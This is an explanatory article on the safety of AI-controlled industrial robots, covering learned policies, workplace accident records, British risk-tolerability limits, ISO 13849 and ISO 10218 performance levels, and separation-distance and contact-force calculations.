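# Risk-aware decision-making for AI-controlled robots in industry and infrastructure

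## Physical AI at work and how its safety is described

Physical AI means robots and other machines that act on the physical world and learn part of their perception, planning or control from data rather than getting it from a programmer's instructions. In industry, the term covers arms that pick mixed parts out of bins, mobile robots that navigate warehouses on their own, inspection drones and, more recently, humanoids. The typical robot at work is still an older kind of machine. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reported a record of over five million industrial robots in the world's factories.

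An engineer programs a conventional industrial robot by leading its arm through a series of points or typing them in, and the controller then repeats that path for months. The arm usually cannot sense its surroundings, so it will close its gripper on air if a casting is ten centimetres out of place, and it will hit a person standing in its path. Factories therefore put the robot behind a fence, with a gate that cuts the power when someone opens it. Safety depends on keeping people out while the robot moves, and hardly at all on what the robot does inside the fence.

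A learned robot computes its motion from what its cameras show at that moment. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) uses notation from the robotics literature to describe this as a ~ π(· | o, g). The trained network π, called the robot's "policy", produces a probability distribution from the observations so far, o, and the goal or instruction, g, and the action a is drawn from that distribution. Nobody can check the robot's motions one by one in advance, because there is no list of them. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at Keysight Technologies, says that a language model does not always give him the same output for the same prompt, which he considers unacceptable where safety is at stake. Engineers can remove this randomness by fixing the network and always taking its most likely action. The harder problem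 is that they can't list every scene the robot will encounter.

### The layers of a robot

Several layers sit between an order and the motors. Take a mobile robot in a warehouse with the instruction "move to the target pallet". A task planner breaks the instruction into steps: leave the dock, enter the aisle, stop at the rack. The learned policy produces the next short motion from the camera images and the current step. A motion controller, which is ordinary control engineering, turns that motion into motor commands many times a second and enforces limits on speed and acceleration. Beside all of this run the safety functions, traditionally on separate hardware with their own sensors: when a laser scanner detects a leg in the protected zone, it stops the drive, whatever command the policy has issued. (Some systems merge the planner and the policy. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is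 a single network that maps images and an instruction to robot actions.)

Or uses this robot to show how an error can pass through the layers. Suppose the robot drives at 1.2 metres per second, takes a quarter of a second to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. It covers 0.3 metres before the brakes act and 0.45 metres while braking, so with a margin of 0.2 metres it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. A pallet hides part of the aisle, and only 0.8 metres are reliably clear. The policy proposes a shortcut because an out-of-date map shows free space. A filter that screens instructions for misuse allows the robot to fetch a pallet. The motion controller may also accept the speed, because it relies on the same map. The robot then drives on, even though each layer worked as intended on the input it had.

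Or's remedy is to add a layer that decides before each action whether the evidence is good enough to act on. He founded and heads the company STATE16 and published the review under its name, so his claim that existing methods leave a gap here deserves some caution. The example does not depend on that claim, and it also shows why engineers keep safety functions separate from the rest of the system. A scanner that does not use the map would stop this robot, provided the scanner has a clear view.

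Some suppliers now want to loosen that separation. In a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in mid-2026, Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia described a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise lets it keep working. He said this requires the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" to exchange information often. A stop that depends on interpreting the scene would interrupt work less than a simple sensor-triggered stop, but it would also reintroduce some of the uncertainty that the separate layer kept out.

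### What the safety words mean

Safety engineers use a few ordinary words strictly. *Harm* is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm or a falling load. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so a fast, heavy arm behind a locked fence is a serious hazard that carries a low risk. A *safety function* is a function whose failure raises the risk at once: stopping when a person enters a zone is one, and gripping a part firmly usually isn't. (Engineers grade the reliability of safety functions in performance levels, which the next section explains.)

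The *operating domain* is the set of conditions under which a system should work, such as lighting, floor, payload and people present. It matters more for a learned robot than for a taught one, because a change a worker would barely notice can alter what the network does. At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel-hub bearings, humanoids from Leju Robotics load and unload parts. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, success rates above 95 percent are feasible in a laboratory, but oil stains on the factory floor, people moving about and shifting light forced the engineers to keep refining their data.

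A *safe state* is a condition that the machine can reach and hold in which it poses no unacceptable risk. For an arm bolted to the floor, this is often just standing still with the brakes on. A walking humanoid has no safe state this simple, because it can fall over when it loses power.

All of this is different from doing the job well. A robot that drops a part has failed at its task. A robot that sets the part down perfectly and strikes the hand of the worker who was straightening the tray has succeeded at its task and caused harm, and the production log may well count the cycle as a success. Something close to this happened in 2022, by the account that David Garrett of the chip company Synaptics gives in Semiconductor Engineering: a chess-playing robot made its move before a child had taken his hand away, and broke his finger. (A dropped part can be a safety matter as well, if it is an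 engine block and someone's foot is underneath.)

Companies' performance figures for humanoids are mostly about dropped parts. The ZhaoFeng robots, about a dozen of them, had run for around 1,000 hours after a year and produced over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98 percent. Banker's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026) reports that a robot from the British company Humanoid moved about 60 containers an hour in a Siemens factory in Germany, working on its own for more than eight hours and completing over 90 percent of its tasks. If those rates apply to single parts and containers, and if the 1,000 hours are a total for all the robots, the ZhaoFeng machines could fail about once per running hour and the Siemens machine up to six times. That may be tolerable for handling work, but it would be far too high a failure rate for a function that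 keeps a hand from being crushed, and neither company's figure measures how reliable that function is.

### The accident record

Robots rarely kill people at work. The first such death in the United States happened in 1979, when a robotic arm that retrieved parts struck a worker at a car plant. The robot kept running, and half an hour passed before anyone found him.

The most careful national count of robot-related deaths at work comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US federal research body for workplace injuries. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the case descriptions in the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 involving stationary robots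 and seven involving mobile robots. In 32 cases, according to the descriptions, a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed the person.

Many of the deaths happened outside routine production work. The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 cases, and 17 of those specify the kind. In 12 of the 17, it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The cases that NIOSH and its state partners investigated in detail follow the same pattern. In 1984 a worker walked into a die-casting cell without shutting off the power, and the robot's arm struck him. Another was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him. Layne notes that the robot still had power in all the investigated cases he describes. For traditional robots, he therefore advises workers to respect the guarded area, and to shut down and lock out the power before any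 non-routine work.

These numbers are uncertain. The older descriptions are short, so the maintenance figure is a lower bound, and Layne thinks his keyword search missed some deaths. NIOSH itself had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than Layne found over a longer period. The most likely reason is that the two counts used different definitions of "robot-related". Layne says that no clear definition of a robot exists, and he included only cases he could confirm.

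Newer figures cover injuries more than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that employers filed with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly resulting in amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly resulting in broken legs and feet.

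The largest set of cases comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which identified 1,076 claims. About 85 percent were for medical care or at most a week off work, one was for a death, and six permanent total disabilities accounted for nearly half the total cost. Fixed robots were involved in 87 percent of the claims. A fifth of the claims came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or loading a machine, and a tenth from slips and falls. The yearly number of claims fell by 51 percent over the period.

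That fall is encouraging, and the study suggests that better safety standards may partly explain it. But the study had no count of robots or of hours worked near them, so nobody can turn the claims into a rate. The state fund also insures only about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Employers with enough money can insure themselves instead, so the data probably omit some of the largest plants.

Layne's count averages fewer than two robot deaths a year. By comparison, the National Safety Council lists forklifts as the source of 84 US work deaths in 2024, and Manufacturing Dive reports 5,070 fatal work injuries of all kinds for that year.

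That low number comes from workplaces where fences kept most people away from most robots, so it is a poor forecast for physical AI. Layne judged that most of his cases involved traditional industrial robots, and neither he nor the Ohio researchers separated robots with learned behavior from programmed ones. The circumstances of the deaths are still relevant to physical AI. People died in unusual moments, close to a machine that had stopped or that they expected to stay still, and a learned robot's training probably includes few such moments.

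### How far learned robots have left the fence

As of October 2026, humanoid robots have not advanced very far into industrial work. At an auto-parts factory, robots from the Oregon company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage, according to Mint. BMW is field-testing a group of humanoids at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from the sewing-technology company Aitu in Chinese garment factories, where the test is to separate two pieces of slippery fabric without distorting them.

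The Chinese company UBTECH claims the biggest deployment, with more than 1,000 of its Walker S2 humanoids in factories during 2025. Mondo's *Koliko su humanoidni roboti danas zapravo korisni*, which draws on reporting in the journal *Nature*, reports that in practice many humanoids work as remote-controlled assistants and an operator takes over when a robot can't finish a task. A remote-controlled humanoid provides little evidence about whether a learned policy is safe near people.

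Production is well ahead of this. City News Service expects Chinese humanoid shipments to rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026, and Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* describes a Leju line that can build about 10,000 a year. These figures cover production and sales, but the manufacturers don't report how many of the robots operate autonomously on a floor shared with workers, without a barrier.

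Makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that they know of no one seriously hurt or killed by their robots. No accident register supports the companies' statement. It may well be true, but it is weak evidence of safety because the robots have worked few hours and spent some of those hours in cages. The same report mentions two viral mishaps outside industry, in which a humanoid danced out of control in a restaurant and one kicked a small child during a performance in China. It reports no serious injury from either. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms).

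In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months and thinks the safety standards for that are nowhere near ready. He points out that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do under ideal conditions, but not how it handles the rare, ambiguous situations that determine whether it is safe.

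A factory with a fence around the robot could rely on the gate switch in those situations. Without a fence, somebody has to determine how uncertain the robot is about the scene in front of it and the result of its next motion, and whether, given that uncertainty, it should carry on, slow down, stop, or ask a person. They also have to establish who must be satisfied that the robot will do so, and what evidence that requires.

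## How much risk is accepted, and how reliable a safety function must be

A company that puts a robot near people has to deal with two easily confused thresholds. The first, which regulators argue about, is the acceptable probability that a worker dies in a given year because of the work. The second, which engineers design to, is the acceptable rate of dangerous failures, per hour of operation, in the function that stops the robot. No fixed formula connects them, because the worker's risk also depends on exposure. The same scanner, with the same failure rate, can guard an empty aisle or a bench where somebody stands all day.

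### The yearly risk to a person

The yearly figures that industry quotes most come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for safety at work, explained how it makes decisions. HSE treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for workers, except for fairly exceptional groups. For members of the public exposed to a risk that someone else imposes, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable" for either group, and usually asks for nothing more unless a further precaution is reasonably practicable. For comparison, the chance of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year.

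Between the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year and 1 in a million, a risk is tolerable only if the employer has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The employer must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. An employer whose factory workers face a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 has therefore not met this duty just by staying under the upper limit. HSE's guidance on the duty is based on what the courts have required of employers.

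The upper limit is generous. Risktec, a safety consultancy, traces the 1 in 1,000 to the risk that high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing faced, and considers it lenient even for oil and gas plants. HSE itself admits that "these limits rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 14,564 in British mining and quarrying, 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. Those figures are old, but they show how little the limit constrains. A robot could make a factory job ten times as deadly as mining was then, with a yearly death rate of about 1 in 1,456, and the job would still be within the limit.

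Most of the protection comes instead from recognised good practice, which HSE expects employers to adopt whatever their own risk estimate shows. If good practice calls for a guard over a moving part, the guard has to be there however briefly the machine runs. For the same reason, a robot arm can't go without a safeguard just because it works near people for only ten minutes a day. International standards count as a source of good practice, so the yearly threshold is linked to the hourly one mostly by standards and hardly at all by calculation.

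New kinds of machine are the difficult case because good practice for them may not exist yet. For these, the regulator compares the hazard with similar ones and looks for other ways to reduce the risk. It also refuses to treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, which is a fair response to makers of humanoid robots who know of no serious injuries so far. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) points out that industry uses the 2001 document widely. The document describes its figures as guidelines that readers should interpret with common sense.

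### From a hazard to a performance level

For the hourly threshold, most machine builders turn to ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of a machine's controls. It contains a decision tree called the risk graph, which DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, explains in detail. The designer imagines the machine without the safety function in question and answers three questions:

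- **Severity.** Would the injury normally heal (S1), or would it be irreversible or fatal (S2)?
- **Exposure.** Do people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes (F2)? If not, the answer is F1, provided they spend no more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there.
- **Avoidance.** Could a person get out of the way under specific conditions (P1), or scarcely at all (P2)?

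The answers lead to a required performance level from a to e. In effect, the tree starts at a and adds two levels if the injury is serious, one if exposure is frequent, and one more if a person could hardly escape. If an arm could crush a hand at a bench where someone reaches in every few minutes, the required level is d if the arm moves slowly enough to dodge and e if it doesn't.

Each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failure rates (PFH). The last column converts the upper limit of each band into years of non-stop running. The other common machinery standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels instead. *Safety of Machinery*, Lundteigen's course text based on the current editions of the standards, shows the two scales side by side.

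| Performance level | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper edge, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 year |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The failure rate applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to whatever stops the motion. Engineers add up the rates of the parts, so a function that has to stop five drives at once can miss its required level even though each drive would meet it alone. DGUV therefore advises designers to count only the drives that endanger a person where that person stands.

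The risk graph is less exact than it looks. Lundteigen works through the example of a circular saw whose blade should stop when the operator opens the door. The injury could be fatal, the blade is easy to see and there is room to step back. Lundteigen's answer is performance level d, which is right only if exposure counts as frequent. However, the calculation that follows assumes that the operator opens the door about once a day, and by the 15-minute rule a short daily visit would be F1, which gives c. Competent engineers could defend either answer, but the permitted failure rate at the upper edge of the band is three times as high for c as for d.

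IEC 62061 uses finer scores but has the same weakness. The designer scores exposure, the probability of the hazardous event and the chance of avoiding harm, then adds the three scores and looks up the sum in a table. Suppose death is possible, people enter at least once an hour (5 points) and they could rarely get away (3 points). If the dangerous movement happens "rarely" (2 points), the sum is 10 and the safety function needs SIL 2. If it is "possible" (3 points), the sum is 11 and the function needs SIL 3, which means its allowed failure rate is ten times lower.

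The designer of a learned robot doesn't know how likely it is to make a dangerous movement. ISO 13849-1 allows the required level to drop by one step where that probability is low. Its examples of supporting evidence are reliability data, including data on the machine's ordinary controls, and the accident history of comparable machines. A new humanoid with a trained policy has little of either, so its maker would struggle to justify the lower level. It is also harder to argue that people could avoid the hazard. People who work next to a taught robot know where not to stand, but a learned robot has no fixed path for them to memorise. This favours choosing P2, which raises the required level by one.

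Neither method uses a figure for the yearly risk of death. DGUV concedes that the likelihood and severity of an accident may not be known when the designer sets the level. The levels reflect a committee's judgement of what is adequate rather than a calculation from a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

### Default levels for industrial robots

Designers of industrial robot cells normally start from the robot standard, ISO 10218, rather than the risk graph, because a standard for one kind of machine takes precedence over the general ones, according to the draft of ISO 13849-2 from ISO (2026). The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for the safety-related control functions and a structure in which no single fault disables the function. Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, writes in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the 2025 edition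 largely drops this blanket rule and gives each safety function its own default requirement.

An emergency stop needs PL c or SIL 1. Three other functions need PL d or SIL 2: the protective stop, which a scanner or gate switch triggers without anyone pressing a button; the reduced-speed function, which holds the robot to at most 250 millimetres per second; and the enabling function, typically a switch that a person must keep pressed while working close to a live robot. The emergency stop probably has the lowest level because it is a backup for when guards have failed or someone has bypassed them, and it depends on a person noticing the danger in time anyway.

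A designer who finds a default too strict or too lax can replace it with the result of a comprehensive risk assessment, but this requires more documentation. Published accounts disagree on how binding the list is. Umbreit calls the annex that contains it informative, meaning guidance, but says a designer still has to justify any departure. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, lists the annex as normative in *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), meaning that anyone who claims to follow the standard has to follow the annex.

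The rule about structure has loosened too. Markus Winter of the automation company KEBA, interviewed in KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) while the new edition was still a draft, said that a function with a failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would no longer need the fault-tolerant structure. He wondered whether single-channel safety systems were coming to robotics. If they are, a low enough failure rate can take the place of a second channel. That matters for learned systems because a second channel of a different design can also catch some mistakes that aren't caused by worn-out parts.

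Part 1 of the standard, which covers the robot itself, now sorts robots into two classes. Jacek Taczała of Mitsubishi Electric gives the limits for Class I as a mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons (roughly the weight of 5 kilograms) and a speed of 250 millimetres per second. The limits apply to what the arm can physically do, so a strong arm that software keeps slow is still in Class II. PL b is usually enough for Class I robots. Nearly every robot that does useful work in a factory is in Class II, and a 90-kilogram humanoid would be too.

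These defaults do not apply to large parts of physical AI. For example, Part 2 does not cover hazards that arise when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform, works underground or in a nuclear environment, or operates where the public has access (ISO, 2025). For a mobile robot that picks from warehouse shelves, Part 2 therefore covers the arm but not the hazards of driving around. For hazards that Part 2 leaves out, the designer has to find another standard or go back to the risk graph.

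### From failures per hour to deaths per year

A calculation with illustrative inputs shows how the two thresholds relate. A worker spends 1,600 hours a year in a hall with a robot. The function that should stop the robot fails dangerously once in a million hours, the upper limit of the failure rate for PL d. The worker is within the robot's reach 10 percent of the time, and 1 percent of dangerous failures that occur while the worker is within reach are fatal.

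1,600 × 0.000001 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0000016

That is 1.6 deaths in a million worker-years, just above the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable and about 600 times below its limit for workers, which is 1 in 1,000 a year. That limit is weak. By the same calculation, the risk would reach it only if the stop function failed about once every 1,600 hours, or once per working year, which is worse than PL a and more often than any robot standard would allow.

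The inputs differ a lot in quality. The employer can get the working hours from a timesheet, and engineers can calculate the failure rate from component data, with the caveats discussed below. The share of failures that kill is close to a guess. Deaths made up about 0.1 percent of the Ohio compensation claims, but nobody records failures that cause no injury. A heavy arm at head height could easily kill in 10 percent of cases. Raising the share from 0.1 to 10 percent raises the result from 0.16 to 16 in a million.

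The 10 percent for being in reach holds only if the failure is over in a moment or the control system notices it and stops the robot. If a scanner fails silently on Monday morning and nobody finds out until Friday, a worker who is in reach for a tenth of the time will almost certainly be in reach at some point that week, so the factor rises from 0.1 to nearly 1. The accident record also supports a higher factor, since many of the people robots killed had gone up to the machine because something was wrong with it, so presence and malfunction were not independent. With a factor of 1 and a 10 percent fatality rate, the yearly risk is 160 in a million, or 1 in 6,250, even though the stop function is still PL d.

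The chain also covers only deaths from the failure of one function on one robot. Ten such robots around the same worker would multiply the result by ten. Most robot injuries are not fatal. On the original assumptions, if one in five of the failures with someone in reach caused a lasting injury, the yearly chance of such an injury would be 32 in a million. HSE's yearly limits apply only to deaths, but the risk graph puts a lost hand and a death in the same category, S2, and requires the same reliability for both.

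### When the robot is wrong and nothing is broken

A dangerous failure rate describes parts that wear out or break, as when a relay contact welds shut or a sensor output sticks. Engineers take component failure rates from data sheets and combine them using formulas that usually assume each rate stays constant over time. In its catalogue summary of a draft report on these formulas, ISO warns users to check that this assumption fits their system.

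A neural network can fail to detect a person even when all the hardware works correctly. It will probably fail again in the same scene, and so will the network in every other robot with the same software. Safety engineers call a failure *systematic* if its cause lies in the specification, the design, the manufacture or the way people use the product, so that only a change there can remove it. Failures caused by ordinary software bugs are systematic, and those caused by poor training fit this definition well.

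ISO 13849-1 assigns no rate to systematic failures. To claim a performance level, the manufacturer needs both a calculated failure rate and a set of measures that can't be quantified. DGUV warns that even the best failure figures are of no benefit if the designer has overlooked something fundamental. Some of the measures are meant to prevent mistakes before the machine goes into service. These include a written specification, correct dimensioning, function tests, documentation and a disciplined software development process. Others limit the damage during operation. For example, the designer can make the machine stop when it loses power, add automatic self-tests, or use two channels of different design.

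The measures that work during operation carry over to neural networks fairly well, because they don't depend on why a channel went wrong. A laser scanner that stops the arm will stop it whether the camera network failed because of a broken chip or mistook a crouching worker for a crate. But the two channels have to be different. DGUV gives the example of two standard controllers that back each other up, where a single voltage surge can disable both. Two copies of one network are worse, since any scene that fools the first will fool the second, and two networks trained on the same images may not be much better.

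The measures for avoiding mistakes carry over less well to neural networks. They depend on someone being able to specify correct behaviour and trace an error to its cause. This is easy for a gate switch, because the rule is that the robot must not move while the gate is open. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for which patterns of pixels are a person, so training images serve as the specification, and retraining the network to fix one miss can introduce another. A manufacturer could complete the whole checklist, document the network thoroughly, and still not know its error rate.

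Ordinary safety software has never had a credible failure rate either, and industry has accepted this for decades. That is a good argument against demanding a PFH for a neural network as though conventional code had one. But a second engineer can read a conventional safety program from start to finish, and its inputs are often a handful of switches. A network that processes camera images can't be reviewed this way, and it has far more inputs.

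Suppose a camera network detects 99.99 percent of the people who enter a robot's zone, and someone enters ten times an hour. The network then misses one person every 1,000 hours on average. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so to match it the network could miss only one entry in ten million. The comparison is rough, because PFH was never meant to include misses of this kind, but either kind of failure can injure the person in the zone.

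The simplest solution is the traditional one of keeping the neural network outside the safety function, so that the scanner's performance level can be interpreted as usual. If the network itself has to recognise the person, the hardware's probability of dangerous failure per hour covers only part of the risk, and the network's maker needs other evidence from testing and from newer standards written for AI.

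### Who decides what is tolerable

Calling a risk tolerable assumes that people put up with it in return for some benefit. HSE says the usual benefits include employment and cheaper production, and that the boundaries of what is tolerable are negotiated and reflect the values of those involved. The idea goes back to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its head, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE recorded in the document that followed that he wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation. The Open University similarly teaches that scientists measure the risk, while society as a whole decides what is tolerable, with no group entitled to a bigger say.

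A warehouse robot doesn't fit this picture well, because the owner gets the savings while the worker in the next aisle gets the added risk and perhaps fewer shifts. A contract cleaner who crosses the floor twice a night is also exposed and gains nothing. The yearly limits depend on whether someone counts as a worker or as a member of the public on whom others impose a risk, not on who profits from the machine. The choice of limit hardly matters in the original calculation, because 1.6 in a million is far below both, but the pessimistic version's 1 in 6,250 is within the limit for workers and over the limit for the public. There is a decent case for holding a robot to the public limit where the people exposed to it gain nothing from it.

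Weighing costs against benefits would not protect these people. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million for this purpose. If a robot's risk of killing a worker is 1.6 in a million a year, removing that risk entirely would be worth £1.60 a year, and even ten times that wouldn't pay for a scanner. The scanner is fitted because good practice requires it, regardless of this calculation. HSE has also acted on unfairness when the average risk was tiny. Gas in the home killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, but some landlords were saving money by skipping safety checks and leaving their tenants at risk, so HSE enforced the rules firmly.

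It therefore matters who writes the good practice. KEBA describes the national groups that work on ISO 10218 as made up of manufacturers, users, employers' liability insurance associations and other stakeholders. "Users" here most likely means the companies that run robots, which would leave the people who stand next to the robots among the "other stakeholders". In Britain, by contrast, representatives of employers and employees sat on the committees that recommended exposure limits for chemicals, and the proposals then went out for public consultation. British employers must also involve safety representatives in managing risks at their own sites, but by then the default levels are fixed. At the site, a designer can go below a default only by using a comprehensive risk assessment. Workers have the most to lose at that point, and they know better than the designer how often somebody actually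 reaches into the cell.

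## Limits on contact force and on distance to people

A performance level describes how rarely the function that stops a robot fails. It doesn't specify how far from a person the robot has to stop, or how hard it may hit someone if it doesn't stop in time. Two methods set these limits for robots that work without a fence. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) makes harm less likely by keeping enough distance for the robot to stop before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows contact but limits its force and pressure to reduce the severity of any harm.

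ISO published both methods in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 absorbed most of it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The distance formula is now in a normative annex, so an integrator (the company that builds the robot into a workplace) has to use it. The force limits are only in an informative annex, but the main text refers to them and requires the integrator to measure the force and pressure of contacts. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be collaborative, as the same arm could be harmless with a foam gripper but dangerous with a knife.

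### Keeping enough distance

The protective separation distance is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. It is the sum of six parts. The table shows the calculation for a robot that moves towards a person at 1.0 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes to a stop in 0.3 seconds at constant deceleration.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
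|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel while it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's stopping distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion distance | set by the sensor | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty of the person's position | set by the sensor | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty of the robot's position | set by the robot | 0.02 |
| Total | | 1.21 |

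The 1.6 metres per second is a walking speed, which designers use when nothing measures the person's actual speed. The intrusion distance is how far a part of the body can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. For a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives this distance as 8(d − 14) millimetres. Here d is the curtain's detection capability, roughly the width in millimetres of the smallest object it will always detect. A curtain with a detection capability of 30 millimetres therefore adds 128 millimetres. The same rules assume 2.0 metres per second for a reaching arm, which would raise the total in the table to 1.37 metres.

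The distance the person walks makes up more than half of the 1.21 metres. A slower robot needs less room mainly because it stops sooner, so the person has less time to walk. With the same brakes, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would need 0.81 metres.

The formula also works in the other direction, from the distance a robot has to the speed it may use. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges it as

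v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's deceleration, T is its reaction time, S is the current distance and C is the sum of the fixed allowances, which is 0.32 metres in the example. With a deceleration of 3.33 metres per second squared, the formula gives 1.0 metre per second at a distance of 1.21 metres, as it should. At 0.8 metres the robot may move at up to 0.49 metres per second, and at 0.48 metres it must stand still.

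If the uncertainty in the sensor's measurement of the person's position rises from 0.10 to 0.30 metres, for example because of dust or poor light, the required distance becomes 1.41 metres. The floor area that people must keep out of around a single moving point then grows by 36 percent. If the person stays at 1.21 metres, the robot has to slow to 0.76 metres per second.

Published examples of this calculation are worth checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for an arm that moves at 5 metres per second and stops in 0.1 seconds, before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty of the person's position. It uses a stopping distance of 0.05 metres, but at constant deceleration the arm would travel 0.25 metres while braking, which would raise this figure to about 0.44 metres.

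A correct distance calculation can also go out of date as brakes wear, motors heat up, payloads change, floors get slippery and lenses get dirty. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, the braking weakens to 1.2 metres per second squared and the uncertainty allowance grows by 0.10 metres. The required distance rises from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase, far more than the sensor does. A person standing 2.0 metres away, just outside the original distance, is then 0.86 metres too close.

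The stopping time of a walking robot is hard to determine. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* studies a humanoid behind a light curtain and finds that its stopping time depends on the policy that keeps it balanced and on where it is in its stride when the stop command arrives. The humanoid can also walk towards the curtain, so its approach speed adds to the person's. The study restricts the robot's route and speed, uses the longest stopping time measured, and presents the resulting distance as a bounded estimate rather than a certified one. This is sensible because the robot could take longer to stop than it did in any test.

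### Limiting the force of a contact

Contact under PFL is either *transient* (free impact), where the robot hits a body part that can move away, or *quasi-static* (clamping), where it traps the body part against something, such as a hand against a table. ISO/TS 15066 classes contacts shorter than half a second as transient. Because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, the specification allows at least twice as much force in transient contact as in quasi-static contact, except on the skull, forehead and face, where the limit does not increase.

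A force limit is not much use to a programmer until it becomes a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the conversion step by step. Treat the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). At that instant the force is at its peak. The kinetic energy that has gone into the spring is

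½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

and μ is called the reduced mass. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F² / 2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within F:

v = F / √(μk)

What happens after the peak doesn't matter, so the result holds whether the arm bounces off or keeps pushing the body part along.

ISO/TS 15066 allows an impact of 280 newtons on the hand, which it models with a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. For a robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms, the reduced mass is 0.577 kilograms and the speed limit is 280 / √(0.577 × 75,000), or about 1.35 metres per second. The chest has the same force limit, but the specification models it with a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. For the same robot, this gives a reduced mass of 10.9 kilograms and a speed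 limit of 0.54 metres per second. The table adds two more body regions, and its last column gives the speed limit for a body part that can't move.

| Body region | Clamping limit | Impact limit | Stiffness | Mass | Speed, free impact | Speed, body part trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Forearm | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.20 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
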